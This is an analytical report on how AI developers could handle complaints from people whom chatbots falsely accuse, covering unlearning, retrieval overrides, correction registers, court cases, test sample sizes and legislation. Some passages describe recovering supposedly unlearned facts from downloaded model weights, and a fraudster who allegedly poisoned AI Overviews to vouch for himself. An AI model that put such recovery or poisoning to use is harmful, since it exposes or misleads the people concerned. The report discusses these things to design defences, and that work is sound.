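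Training a model to refuse questions about one name at a time protects only people who have complained. A model that declined to answer whenever it had too little information about a person would protect others too. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found signs of such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model seemed to decline by default, unless internal features that respond to familiar names switched that default off. When the researchers activated those features for an unfamiliar name, the model made up answers. This suggests that people like Bernklau are at particular risk, because a journalist's byline can make his name familiar to a model that has learned little about him. Developers could train models to answer only when the fact is familiar as well as the name, but the models would then refuse more questions they could have answered correctly.

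### Models that people download

People who download a model such as Google's Gemma can run it without the developer's filter or any correction the developer's search system would have supplied. Of these fixes, only a change to the weights is part of the download, and it doesn't affect copies downloaded earlier.

Someone who has a model's weights can also more easily recover what unlearning was supposed to remove. Hu and colleagues trained a model on the private details of 400 invented people and then made it forget some of them. One unlearned model usually produced nonsense when asked directly for a postcode, but the researchers recovered up to 97% of the forgotten postcodes by examining the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. Unlearning had made the right answers less likely in a recognisable way without removing them. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows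 that a ROME edit also leaves a mathematical signature, which helps reveal which layer and which kind of fact someone changed.

How much it matters that someone can recover unlearned information depends on the complaint. Someone who recovers a home address can turn up at the door. But someone who recovers the false claim about Holmen is unlikely to believe it, because they know the developer tried to suppress it. For false statements, the greater danger is that the claim comes back by accident, after someone compresses the model or asks in another language.

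### Whether unlearning counts as erasure

Because Nolte and colleagues regard weights as personal data, they treat even uploading, downloading or fine-tuning a model as processing that data. The case against using unlearning to satisfy the right to erasure is that it changes a model's behaviour without showing that the data has gone. Staufer notes that approximate methods have no provable guarantees and require someone to already know which facts the model holds about the person. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) adds that further training may change how a model retrieves a fact instead of removing the fact, particularly when the target is a whole person with many connected facts. Maini and colleagues cite work showing that sometimes nobody can verify unlearning, even with a complete record of the training.

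One reply is that the law does not require mathematical certainty, because the EDPB's anonymity test covers only means reasonably likely to be used. If the developer keeps the weights private, a user who can only type questions can't carry out Hu and colleagues' recovery, so unlearning that withstands varied questioning might be enough. The argument is much weaker for a downloadable model, where the same recovery takes little more than technical skill.

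A second reply is that erasure may be the wrong standard for false statements. Under the accuracy principle, what matters for Holmen is that people who ask about him no longer read the false claim that he killed his children. Unlearning could help with that even if the developer can't prove that every trace of the claim is gone. But a developer that relies on this reply should tell him that the model no longer produces the claim in its tests, not that it has deleted his data.

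## Retrieval overrides: giving the model a correction when it answers

A retrieval override changes the text a model receives before it answers. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it requires no further training. A developer can stop the system from using a bad page about someone, or add a correction to the pages it finds. Both changes are easy to reverse.

### How a search assistant builds an answer about a person

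When someone asks a chatbot with web search about a person, the product typically goes through these steps:

1. The model turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages.
3. The software selects some of the pages and copies excerpts from them.
4. It gives the model these excerpts, along with the question and the developer's standing instructions.
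5. The model writes an answer, usually with links, drawing on the excerpts and on what it learned in training.

None of these steps reliably identifies the person. Forrester explains in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce a False AI Answer* that the system looks for pages that match a name and details such as a job, an institution or a city. If two people share enough of these, the model may describe them as one person.

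Suppose an employer asks the model about Daniel Weber, the teacher in Bremen, and the search returns three pages: his school's staff list, an accurate newspaper report about the Daniel Weber in Vienna who has a fraud conviction, and a page from a profile site that confuses the two men and calls the teacher a fraudster. Once the teacher has complained, the developer can intervene at three points.

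| Intervention | What the developer does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude a source | Stops using the profile site for questions about Daniel Weber | The model may merge the staff list and the newspaper report by itself |
| Add a correction | Gives the model a verified note that the teacher in Bremen is not the man in the Vienna case | The system may not find the note, or the model may ignore it |
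| Require support | Compares every damaging claim in the draft with the pages and removes any claim they don't support | The profile site supports the false claim, so the claim passes if that page is still there |

The newspaper report should stay available for questions about the man in Vienna. Excluding the profile site may not be enough, because Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news* found that AI search tools cited copies of articles.

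The support check has to confirm that the source and the answer are about the same person, as well as compare their words. If the checker ignores which Daniel Weber the answer is about, the newspaper report fully supports the sentence "Daniel Weber committed fraud". *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) argues that an audit should check whether an answer preserves a material relationship, and not only whether a citation supports its words. Here, that relationship is between the conviction and the man in Vienna. The paper describes software for such checks but has no results yet on how accurately the software judges real answers.

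### Two professors in Aachen

A regional court in Aachen recently dealt with an error of this kind in Google's AI Mode. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that a doctor left his post as chief physician and professor at a university hospital in June 2026. In August, a colleague searched for his name with the German word for suspension from work and got an account of his suspension, criminal conviction and employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor. The supposed offence was sexual coercion, according to Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*.

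The doctor explained the mistake to Google the same day. Google declined to act, even after a formal legal demand. On 24 September the court prohibited three versions of the text without first hearing from Google, which can still challenge the order. The court relied on the Munich judgment about AI Overviews. Google had appealed that judgment but settled before a higher court ruled, Forrester reports, so the appeal will not resolve whether the reasoning is right.

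The Aachen court reasoned that Google could easily have discovered the statements were false by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. That would be a good way to test whether a correction changes the answer, but not whether the complaint is true, because models tend to accept what they are told and a real fraudster's denial might pass too. Google could instead give the model the objections and the retrieved pages, and ask it to identify the passage that connects the conviction to this doctor. A human reviewer could then read that passage.

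### When the correction contradicts what the model learned

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested how readily five models accept text that contradicts their training. It used 450 questions, mostly about films and books, such as who directed a certain film. Each question was paired with one sentence that confidently gave a wrong answer. In some runs, the model saw this sentence before answering. In others, it first answered by itself and then saw the sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. In a separate test with 100 of the questions, the model was told which source to trust.

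The table shows how often each model adopted the supplied answer. "Obscure" subjects are the third with the fewest Wikipedia page views, and "famous" subjects are the third with the most.

| Model | Text shown first: obscure | Text shown first: famous | After its own answer: obscure | After its own answer: famous | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
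| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

These results are encouraging for private individuals, because a model usually follows a correction when it has little information about the subject. The correction should work best if the model receives it before writing anything. Once a chatbot has made an accusation, a later correction in the same conversation may be less effective, particularly for someone well known. DeepSeek's figures are low partly because it hedged, giving neither answer about a quarter of the time when it had answered before receiving the correction.

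The instruction mattered most. When told to rely only on the document, all five models adopted its answer every time. But the sentences supplied in this experiment were false, so a developer can't safely tell a model to believe everything it retrieves. It would be safer to keep verified corrections separate from ordinary web pages and tell the model to trust only the corrections. Telling the model to rely on its own knowledge instead could lead it to accuse someone of an invented crime again.

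The wording of the correction may matter too. Jeripity Venkata compares two older experiments. In one, researchers replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models still gave the answer they had learned in training about 47% of the time. In the other, researchers used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models accepted these about 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to coherence, since a passage with a swapped name still contains details that fit the original. A correction should therefore give a short, consistent account of who the person is, rather than repeat the old accusation with "not" inserted.

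Real complaints may be harder to correct than film trivia. A search can return the correction together with pages that contradict it, and earlier studies cited in the paper found that models then tend to follow the passage that agrees with their training. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) also reports that supplied text is less persuasive on facts that change or people dispute. Many complaints concern such facts, for example a former job or a contested accusation.

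### How often the cited pages support the answer

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports on 55,393 trending US searches run in March and April 2026. The researchers checked 98,020 separate claims from the resulting overviews against the cited pages, and 11.0% failed. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about the remaining 1.4%. The researchers did not collect social media pages, which might have supported some of these claims, but they estimate that at least 5.3% would still have failed. Some of the other failures concerned weather forecasts and similar information that had changed before the researchers saved the page.

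An overview contains about 13 claims on average, so even a low failure rate affects many overviews. About 58% contained at least one claim that failed. Oumi, an AI company, likewise found unsupported facts in about half of the overviews it studied for the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the links rose from 37% to 56%. Google said the study had "serious holes".

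Other AI search products have done worse in different tests. In *DeepTRACE*, an audit using 303 questions, roughly a quarter to nearly half of claims in search modes lacked support, according to *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors*.

Better sources alone would probably not solve this. Xu and colleagues found almost no relationship between the credibility of the cited websites and whether they supported the claims. In an example from Search Engine Land, Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website but still answered that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction.

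Their study also suggests that a developer could automate much of the support check. They used one language model to split each overview into claims and compare these with the cited pages. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked and found the other two too lenient. However, the model missed about one in six facts when splitting the overviews. An accusation missed at that stage would reach the reader unchecked, so a developer should also search the draft answer specifically for damaging claims. The researchers did not test the checker on namesakes, and more than half of their searches were about sport.

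Requiring support would also remove some true accusations when the search misses the right page. That seems acceptable for damaging claims about a named person, since the user can still search further, but requiring support for every statement about a film would be excessive.

### When the correction doesn't reach the right answer

The developer needs to store its corrections somewhere, such as in a register that the software can search by name. If the software checks the register only during a web search, a model that answers without searching won't receive the correction, just as web search protects Holmen only when it runs. The software should therefore check the register whenever a question or a draft answer names someone. It needs to check the draft as well because a user might ask for a list of teachers with fraud convictions, and the answer could name Weber even though the question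 didn't.

The software also has to find the right Daniel Weber. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports that matching a name to the right entity improves with context, and describes a system that stores a short description of each entity to compare against later. Weber's entry could include his profession, school and city. If the user gives only a name, the model should mention that several people share it or ask which one the user means.

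A developer could test this with the design in *Who's Who* (2024), which collects questions about people and things that share a name, with a separate passage about each. For the two Webers, the developer could ask about their jobs, homes and criminal records, and check whether the model ever attributes one man's facts to the other.

Even when the right correction reaches the model, the answer may repeat the accusation to deny it, as the rewritten overview in Munich did. To avoid this, the correction should include an instruction to describe Weber as a teacher and to mention the Vienna case only if the user raises it.

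### What a register of corrections could expose

A register of denials would be dangerous if it leaked, because it would link thousands of names to accusations of fraud, abuse or murder. Users might also get a chatbot to reveal a correction. The developer can reduce this risk by putting only neutral facts in the entries the model reads, such as Weber's job and city, and keeping the complaints and proof of identity in a separate system that few employees can open. It can also give the model only the relevant entry and delete entries that are no longer needed. If the developer also uses a claim filter, it will still have to store the accusation, because the filter needs a record of it.

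People may also try to plant flattering information. The FBI alleges that Daejon Love, an Oregon man, posed on social media as a San Francisco 49ers player and, with an accomplice, defrauded at least 26 women of about $1.3 million. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that some women looked him up online and that search engines and AI sometimes confirmed his story. Love allegedly posted a screenshot of an AI Overview as proof. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes a similar case involving a real company's fictional website. The phone numbers listed for this supposed multinational oil storage firm also belonged to a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office.

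A register is safer than the open web in this respect if reviewers verify each entry and use it only to correct or remove a specific false statement. The register should not accept claims of new achievements. When an answer relies on someone's own posts, it should attribute the claim to that person, for example by saying that Love called himself a 49er rather than that he was one.

It is unclear whether any developer keeps such a register for people who complain. Search Engine Land reports that Google's response to the *Times* mentioned search ranking and safety systems that reduce spam. These systems apply to web pages in general. OpenAI could use either a filter or a retrieval override to keep its promise to people whose removal requests succeed.

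### What non-users can do themselves

Someone who finds a false answer should save the question, the full answer, the links and the date. Löffel Abrar recommends running the search several times to show that the claim comes back. They should then open the links, because the error may come from a page that its publisher can correct. In *Your Biggest AI Search Risk Is Conflicting Information About Your Brand*, Shelby (2026) advises companies to trace and correct the conflicting sources that AI systems retrieve, and the same approach can work for individuals.

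If no existing page caused the error, publishing a reliable one may help. Semrush's *How Feature Upvote fixed Google's wrong AI Overview answer* reports that a company got an AI Overview to state within days that its product had an API. Semrush sells AI search tools, though, and a product feature is much easier to establish than a person's innocence. Still, a page with a few distinguishing details could help a search system tell two people apart. The page might not need to rank highly, since Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results.

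Forrester suggests that AI Mode was filling a gap in the Aachen doctor's public record, which did not explain why he had left his job. A short statement from the hospital might have supplied the reason, though there is no guarantee that Google's AI would have used it. A private person may reasonably not want a public page, especially one that mentions an accusation few people have seen. Publishing a correction also does not notify the developer, so the person should still send a complaint that identifies the false statement.

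## A complaint procedure for developers, step by step

Together, the laws and rulings on credit reports, search results and AI answers cover most of the steps in a complaint like Daniel Weber's, from his first message to a tested fix, but no single one covers them all. The time limits below come from rules for other industries, and nobody seems to have tried them on complaints about chatbots.

| Step | What the developer does | Time limit | Main support | Likely objectors |
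|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive | Takes complaints through one public form, without an account, and sends a dated receipt | Same day | Google's handling of the Munich publishers' letter | The developer's lawyers, because a receipt proves notice |
| Block | Stops a grave accusation for now if a quick search finds no support for it | 48 hours | The TAKE IT DOWN Act's deadline and Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal | Free speech groups, because the block comes before a full check |
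| Verify | Checks who is complaining and compares the claim with its sources | 30 days from the complaint | The Munich judgment and the FCRA | Developers, because they would have to look for evidence |
| Fix | Chooses a lasting remedy that fits the cause of the error | The same 30 days | ChatGPT's name blocks, which hid true facts about Hood | Developers, because blocking a name is cheaper |
| Confirm | Tests the fix, explains the decision and tests again later | With the decision, after a week and after each model update | Copilot's accusations against Bernklau, which returned within days | Complainants, because a clean test can't prove the claim is gone |
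| Appeal | Gives the case to a new reviewer, then to an outside body | 90 days | The DSA's dispute bodies | Developers, who would pay, and publishers, who would want a hearing |

### Receiving the complaint

Brian Hood struggled even to find out whom to write to at OpenAI. Researchers who find faults in AI systems have similar trouble. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 fault-reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

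FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built in response, has six required questions and asks others only when earlier answers make them relevant. It can send one report to several developers at once, which would help Weber if several chatbots had drawn on the same web page. It seems to cover his complaint, since it accepts reports of any flaw, including one that has already harmed someone. But it was built mainly for researchers, and it doesn't oblige developers to reply. It can also pass reports to incident databases, some of which publish them, and Holmen would probably not want the murder story published there.

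A developer could copy the short form and the routing. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it and the person's location to fix a fault. Weber may know only that an employer "asked a chatbot", so those fields should be optional. The form should require the disputed sentences, each marked separately, and a way to reply to the complainant. A neighbour who came across the story about Holmen should be able to report it without giving a name.

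Letters that reach the wrong department should get a case number and go to the complaints team, since the Munich court counted even a misdirected email as notice. A receipt that lists the reported sentences would help a developer sued over a new accusation, because it shows that the company did not know about it. Lawyers will still dislike receipts, since they are also evidence of what the company knew.

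### Checking the claim

How much proof of identity a developer needs depends on what the person wants. Someone who asks the developer to hide a true fact should have to show that the fact is about them. If the system has invented a murder, even an impostor's request to remove the claim does little harm, because no true information is lost. The reviewer then mainly needs a few details, such as a job and a city, to distinguish the complainant from other people with the same name.

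The reviewer will then try to reproduce the answer, and may well fail. If a false claim appears in a share $p$ of answers, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a claim appears in 2% of answers, a reviewer who asks 20 times has about a 67% chance of never seeing it ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$). The reviewer would need to ask 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Failure to reproduce an answer is therefore no reason to reject a screenshot of it. The developer can check the screenshot against its logs, if it has them. People can fake screenshots, but if a fake leads the developer to block an unsupported accusation, readers lose almost nothing.

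Whether the claim has a source matters more. It also determines who should have to provide further evidence and which fix is likely to last.

| What the reviewer finds | Who has to bring more evidence | Lasting fix |
|---|---|---|
| No page supports the claim | The developer | Filter the claim, and train later models to say they don't know |
| The page is about a namesake | Nobody | Add a correction that tells the two people apart |
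| The page does not say what the answer says | Nobody | Remove damaging claims that the cited pages don't support |
| Only anonymous posts support the claim | The developer | Attribute the claim to the posts or leave it out |
| A reliable report about the right person supports it | The complainant | None, unless the evidence shows that the report is wrong |

The first four rows follow the Munich judgment and the FCRA's rule on unverifiable entries. The last row is closer to the CJEU's rule for search engines. The difficult part is deciding which sources are reliable, and small news sites have reason to worry that a developer will trust only large ones.

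### Blocking before the check is finished

Thirty days is a long time for a chatbot to keep calling someone a murderer, so the quick block should cover accusations of crime, sexual misconduct or serious professional wrongdoing. Minor errors, such as a wrong birthday, can wait. The block should also cover a private person's home address, and that person should not have to confirm that the address is right.

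The block should stop the accusation and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. It will still stop some harmless answers, as the filter arithmetic for rare claims showed, so the developer should replace it once a better fix works. If the reviewer finds a reliable source for the accusation, the developer should lift the block. If nobody has found one after the 30 days, the block should stay, because otherwise a developer could restore the accusation by doing nothing.

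Free speech groups could fairly object that a politician might use such a block to hide a scandal in the week before an election. The developer should therefore not block a claim if the quick search finds a credible news report or public record that supports it, and should decide that complaint sooner than the others.

### How many clean answers are enough

After a fix, the developer wants to show that the claim is now rare. Suppose it collects $n$ answers and none contains the claim. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $p$, it needs

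$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For a rate of 1%, this gives 299 answers. The confidence level means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a test of 299 answers would have less than a 5% chance of finding no errors.

| Clean answers, with no failures | Rate the test can rule out | False answers a month that could remain at 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% or more | Up to about 139 |
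| 149 | 2% or more | Up to about 20 |
| 299 | 1% or more | Up to about 10 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more | Up to about 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. But ten readers a month is a lot for a false story about a double murder, so the most serious claims about people whom users often look up need the longest tests. If people ask about Weber only ten times a year, a 1% rate would produce one false answer a decade, so 299 clean answers are probably enough.

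The formula assumes independent tests of the same kind of query. Each test should be a fresh conversation, and if the product reuses a saved answer, the developer may be testing only one text across 299 requests. Mixing wordings also weakens the result. Suppose a developer spreads its test over ten wordings, with about 30 answers each, and the claim appears in 5% of answers to just one of them. There is about a 21% chance that none of those 30 answers will contain the claim.

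A developer also must not repeat the whole test until it passes. If the true rate is 1%, a single run of 299 has about a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of 14 runs passes is about 51%. The developer should keep every result, including failures, and change the fix before testing again.

The test has to use the product's own settings. Engineers often test a model by making it always pick the most likely next word, which gives steady results but hides rarer answers. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had supposedly forgotten TOFU's invented authors, using questions about them and allowing more randomness in the word choice. With a method called LoUK, a single answer revealed the fact 4.9% of the time, but at least one of 128 answers revealed it for 60.2% of questions.

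A model retrained without those authors scored 62.2% on the same measure, so many of the hits were probably lucky guesses rather than memorized facts. To someone falsely accused by a chatbot, it makes no difference whether the accusation was memorized or a guess. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that seemed to leak nothing when it always picked the most likely word, but the researchers could not rule out an expected leakage above 10% for 38% of the questions.

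Thousands of answers per complaint may be too many for routine cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each query is to produce an unwanted answer, and uses the highest values to forecast failures at up to 1,000 times as many queries. The paper tests this method on behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry. It might also work for false accusations, but that would need testing.

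### Reasons, appeals and published figures

The decision should address each disputed sentence and list the pages the reviewer checked, the fix, the products the fix covers and the test results. This gives the complainant something specific to challenge.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right, modelled on due process, to contest AI decisions such as those on university admissions and loans. A chatbot's statement is not a decision in that sense, but the developer's refusal to correct it is, even if a person decided to refuse. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) comes closer to what Weber needs. It calls for easy filing, defined timelines, and impartial reviewers who can see the record and whose authority does not depend on the provider's consent.

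The last condition matters most. Platforms often sent Appeals Centre Europe nothing, or took no action after losing. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that a company may have an incentive to hide its errors, because admitting them can reduce trust in it or expose it to liability. A new reviewer inside the company has the same incentive, so an outside body should be able to review the complaint afterwards.

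Some errors affect a whole group. If a model confuses one court reporter with the defendants in his articles, it may do the same to other court reporters. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* argues that groups should also have a right to contest AI. A journalists' union could use such a right to demand a fix for all its members, most of whom will never see what a chatbot writes about them.

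Developers should also publish how many complaints they received, how long they took to handle them, how many claims reappeared after a fix and how many refusals the outside body reversed. As with the credit bureaus' figures, these numbers mean little unless everyone counts a "resolved" complaint in the same way.

### People who want to hide true statements

Any easy way to remove false claims will also attract people who want to remove true ones. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) cites an analysis of Lumen, a public archive of takedown requests, which found that 30 senders had made 34,000 requests against 550 domains, mostly news sites. The targeted articles generally concerned allegations of misconduct, corruption or sexual harassment against the same set of people. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes fraudulent copyright notices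 against articles about a struck-off solicitor. Press Gazette reports that people copied *Byline Times* articles, posted the copies with earlier dates and then accused the newspaper of infringement.

Official-looking documents can also be forged. Volokh, writing for Reason, found about 700 seemingly legitimate American libel orders that people had sent to Google between 2012 and October 2016, and over 90 others that appeared to be forgeries, roughly one in nine of the total.

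Nobody knows how often such requests succeed. Search Engine Journal notes that a notice in Lumen's archive shows what someone asked for, not whether the platform complied. Google says it declines requests it identifies as abusive, though at least one disputed notice passed its checks in 2026.

Requiring a signed statement that the complaint is true would deter some people, but reviewers would still need to check the complaint. American copyright law makes people who send takedown notices declare, under penalty of perjury, that they may act for the copyright owner, yet people have still sent false notices. Reviewers should confirm court orders with the court, look for the earliest archived copy of a disputed article, and check whether someone has recently had the article removed. Otherwise a fraudster could use a false copyright notice to get a news report taken down and then complain, correctly,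 that the chatbot's claim has no source.

If a claim rests on journalism or a public record, or the complainant holds public office, any removal should require approval from someone trained to weigh the public interest. In difficult cases, this reviewer could ask the publisher for its evidence.

The American credit complaint system shows how safeguards can become obstacles. In response to a surge in complaints, the CFPB has added two-factor authentication for online accounts and tells third parties to disclose their involvement. According to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*, complainants must also attest that what they say is true. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* objects that the agency is deliberately creating barriers and gave no evidence of widespread abuse.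 The growth in complaints is not enough to show such abuse, because an easier form and more errors would also produce it.

The table of findings reduces this conflict. If a chatbot had no basis for an accusation, the person who complains should win with very little paperwork, even if he is lying. Extra safeguards are therefore worth the trouble mainly when the accusation has a good source.

### What it would cost, and who should pay

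Google received about 177,000 delisting requests in Europe in 2024. If a large AI developer received as many complaints in a year and each took an hour to review, it would need about 110 full-time reviewers working 1,600 hours a year. The largest developers can afford that. Serious or disputed cases would take longer, but many requests would take only a few minutes.

Testing should cost much less. If generating and checking an answer costs a cent, a test of 299 answers costs about $3, and repeating it for 50,000 closed complaints after a model update costs about $150,000. Developers may recover part of this expense. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which is about government systems, notes that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run.

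The outside review is harder to fund. Under the DSA, the person pays little or nothing and the platform bears most of the cost. That seems fair for AI answers too, because the developer chose to offer a product that describes people. But if the developer must pay a fee whenever someone like Weber disputes a refusal, and pays nothing when it grants a complaint, it will save money by granting weak complaints too, including those from people hiding real crimes.

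An annual levy based on each developer's number of users would avoid this, because the bill would not depend on any single decision. The body could use part of the money to recheck a sample of granted complaints, which nobody has a reason to appeal. Large developers would object to paying for careless competitors' mistakes, so the levy could rise for companies whose decisions the body often reversed, whether they had granted or rejected the complaint. Small developers could pay a token amount. Public funding would be simpler, but the cuts at the CFPB show how quickly a government can withdraw it.

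Individuals should pay nothing unless they clearly act in bad faith. Firms could pay a deposit and get it back unless they clearly act in bad faith.

### Bills and standards

Most recent proposals protect the person who uses a chatbot. New Jersey's A5607, which was still in committee in November 2026, would require providers to ensure that using their chatbots does not injure "a user" (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The bill would also generally limit the storage of chat logs to two years, which would restrict how far back a developer could look for people who had read a false accusation.

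New York's S5668 likewise concerns wrong information "provided to a user", according to PRIA's *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information*. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* sorts the year's American chatbot bills under headings such as disclosure, age verification and data protection, but has no heading for complaints by people whom chatbots describe.

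City & State's *Bill to add AI disclaimers appears ready to pass this session* (2024) reports that New York lawmakers backed a bill to require warnings that AI output may be wrong after Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against their colleagues. Even though lawmakers were the targets, the bill focused on informing users, and a warning would not have removed the allegations.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) goes further: it counts "reputational injury" as harm and would make developers liable for a defective product even to someone who has no contract with them. Weber could therefore try to sue. A firm might not be able to, because the section on lawsuits lists individuals and attorneys general but not companies. The bill also describes itself as not "implicating expressive speech", so developers could argue that it does not cover what a chatbot writes. It contains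 no complaint form, deadline or appeal, and Congress does not appear to have passed it.

A guidance note on generative AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, recommends that states improve remedies, but mainly for users and for people whose freedom of expression the technology restricts. But it also recommends that individuals be able to get evidence of how a system operates, which would help anyone trying to trace a false claim.

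Ryan, Vance and Boley's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* describes a Virginia bill that would extend defamation law to people depicted in synthetic media and let defendants reduce damages by apologising before a lawsuit. It is unclear whether a written answer "depicts" anyone, but a similar rule for chatbots could help non-users by making an apology like the one Google allegedly gave Keene less risky. Legislators could offer the same reduction for a quick correction that the developer had tested.
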